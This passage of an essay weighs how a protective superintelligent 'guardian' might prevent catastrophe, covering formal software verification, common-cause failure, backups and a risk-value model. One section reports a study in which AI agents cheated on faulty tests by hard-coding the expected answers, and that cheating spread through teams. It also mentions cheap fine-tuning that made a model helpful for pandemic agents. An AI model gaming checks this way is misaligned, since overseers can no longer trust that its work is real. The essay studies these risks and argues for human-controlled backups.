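This is a good partial answer to Bostrom, because whether an invention is a black ball depends on the defences people already have. Nielsen observes that a germ can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is immune. Similarly, an engineered virus might devastate today's cities but cause only a manageable outbreak in cities with clean indoor air and fast vaccine production.

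Defensive technology can't stop a dominant recipe for ruin, and it may arrive too late. Nielsen accepts that people have dealt with the early problems of thousands of innovations as those problems arose, but he doubts this will keep working if superintelligence helps people make dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can adapt.

Buterin himself accepts some central control. Coinlive reports that in 2025 he proposed making users, deployers and developers legally responsible for AI, and building a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into industrial computing hardware. An emergency pause on large computing centres would interfere with far fewer people than universal surveillance would. A guardian could likewise rely on defensive technology wherever it works, and use control only against a danger it has identified and cannot defend against.

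### What becomes cheaper

A guardian would probably make most defences cheaper, though not equally. If robots could build Richards's bacteria factories for a tenth of the estimated price, enough factories for the whole US population would cost about 160 dollars per person instead of 1,600, although they would still need steel and natural gas. Better forecasts would also become cheaper, until the guardian reached the limits set by chaos and discoveries nobody had made. A very capable guardian might therefore run out of useful forecasting to do while it could still afford more reserves.

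A guardian would maintain defences better because it would not forget a flood after two generations or cut a maintenance budget before an election. Testing a standby generator weekly instead of yearly could cut the time it spends broken to about a fiftieth, as long as the tests did not damage it.

A guardian would speed up responses most where thinking takes most of the time. It might withdraw a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in seconds instead of 78 minutes. It would speed up vaccines less, because most of the time goes to testing and manufacturing. It could shorten both, but a vaccinated person's immune system would still need time to respond.

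### Removing a weakness without naming an attack

Software, for example, can be protected without anyone predicting the attack. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years. This work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

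The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test shows only what happens with the inputs it tries. Claude proved that, at 239 points where these tests send data into the libraries, the program would exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also fixed some bugs along the way, and the proof checker Rocq verified the results. Under the conditions of the proof, an attack that needs a memory error at one of these points will fail even if it uses a technique nobody has thought of.

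Those conditions are restrictive. EconoTimes explains that the proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, in a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, a far more widely used type of processor. But a proof about a model cannot rule out faults that the model omits, such as a damaged chip.

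Attackers can also exploit logic bugs, where software runs smoothly but breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer order minus three televisions and receive a refund. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that a program never crashes would not rule out most of them.

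Proofs could relieve a shortage of human reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. A computer can check a proof without anyone reading it. People must still decide what the program should do, because a valid proof of the wrong property gives no protection.

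Engineers can sometimes remove a physical weakness in the same way. If a nuclear reactor can cool itself without electricity, losing power cannot by itself cause a meltdown, whether the loss results from a tsunami, sabotage or something unforeseen. Engineers cannot prove this as completely as Claude proved its results, because they cannot be sure their model of the reactor includes everything that matters.

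### The guardian as a common cause of failure

If one guardian made the forecasts, maintained the reserves and directed the response, its failure would weaken every defence layer at once, like the shared causes in the beta-factor model. It might fail because of an attack on its computers or an unnoticed mistake in its reasoning.

Running many copies of the AI would protect against broken hardware but not against a mistake they all share, such as the software error that shut down both of Ariane 5's identical guidance computers. A second AI with a different design would be a better check, though two systems trained on the same human writing might still share some blind spots.

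People might also lose the skills they would need if the guardian failed. In 2025 researchers reported that doctors at four Polish clinics had found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance for some patients. A few months afterwards, the doctors found growths in only 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not a controlled trial, so something else may explain the fall. But if doctors can lose skill within months, a society that had relied on a guardian for a century might have nobody left who could run a power grid.

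The guardian's own projects could create new hazards. If it cooled the climate or replaced the world's crops, one mistake could affect everyone. The guardian could reduce this danger by trying each project on a small scale first.

Turchin calls the idea circular, because the best instrument for preventing catastrophes is also the main risk. He argues that people would get only one attempt at a world-governing AI, since a badly designed one would stop anyone from building another. Nielsen adds that aligning one system does not protect people from others. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. A protective superintelligence might therefore have to defend people against rival AIs built without its restraints.

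### How cheating spreads between AI agents

A guardian would probably work as many cooperating agents, so its behaviour might depend on how they influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected.

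Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Over the next three rounds, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent.

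The results show that testing one copy of an AI may not reveal how a group of copies will behave. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules on their next problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

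Because of that exception, a guardian made of copies could be uniformly reliable or uniformly flawed, and people might not know which. A mixture of different models would be less likely to fail all at once, and Vaid's results suggest that honest agents should be able to warn the others before anyone accepts a piece of work.

### Backups that work without the guardian

How much a backup is worth depends partly on how long people want civilisation to last. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, analyses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

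V = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. Temporary protection adds little. A guardian that eliminated all risk for ten centuries and then disappeared would add just ten centuries of value, because the old risk would return.

Many people who think today's risk is high also believe in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad shows that reducing today's risk has astronomical value only if this dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He thinks this hypothesis is probably false. A successful guardian might make it true, but the later risk would include the risk that the guardian fails.

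Suppose a guardian has a 1 per cent chance per century of failing in a way that kills everyone, but reduces the risk from everything else to 0.1 per cent per century. The table uses Thorstad's formula to compare two improvements.

| Situation | Total risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 20% | 4 |
| Guardian without a backup | 1.1% | 90 |
| The same guardian, but it eliminates every other risk | 1% | 99 |
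| The same guardian, with a backup that saves humanity in nine out of ten of its failures | 0.2% | 499 |

Perfect prediction of every outside hazard would add nine centuries, while an imperfect backup would add about 400 centuries. The numbers are invented, and the last row holds only if survivors soon restore the guardian's protection. Otherwise they would face the old 20 per cent risk again. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that ruin the future without killing everyone, such as permanent tyranny. But whenever the guardian is the largest remaining risk, a backup against its failure is worth more than further protection against anything else.

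Such a backup has to work when the guardian is absent, so it cannot depend on the guardian's computers, factories or permission. It could include food that people know how to grow, power stations with manual controls, and self-sufficient refuges. Buterin's decentralised defences would also qualify if their owners could repair them. Regions could take turns living without the guardian for a week each year, which would keep people's skills in practice and reveal any hidden dependence on it. A guardian could make these arrangements cheaper to build, but people would have to operate them.

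These defences would not protect people against a guardian that turned hostile, because it would know where the refuges were. An independent authority with the power to switch it off might help, though an attacker could misuse the switch. Backups are most useful if the guardian breaks down or makes a mistake.

An aligned guardian would have good reason to support such backups even if it found no fault in itself, because an error in its reasoning could also affect its estimate of how likely it was to be wrong.

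### Conditions that favour each strategy

| Strategy | When it should come first |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The hazard follows known laws or leaves early evidence, a specific countermeasure exists, and there is time to use it |
| Resilience | Unmodelled hazards make up much of the risk, most of them would have familiar effects, and reserves would survive the first shock |
| Control | A cheap invention could devastate civilisation, no defence would work, and a narrow restriction could stop people from making it |

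Asteroids meet the conditions for prediction. Sudden failures of complicated new technology are more likely to meet the conditions for resilience, if they leave survivors. An easy nuclear weapon of the kind Bostrom imagines would justify strict control, but only once someone knew which materials or instructions to restrict.

The order in which a guardian builds its defences also matters, because people would know least about its reliability at the beginning. If it proved to be flawed, food reserves and independent refuges would still be useful, but universal surveillance would be at its most dangerous and people might be unable to end it. A new guardian should therefore start with reserves that people control, expand prediction as its forecasts prove accurate, and impose only restrictions that people can reverse without its consent.
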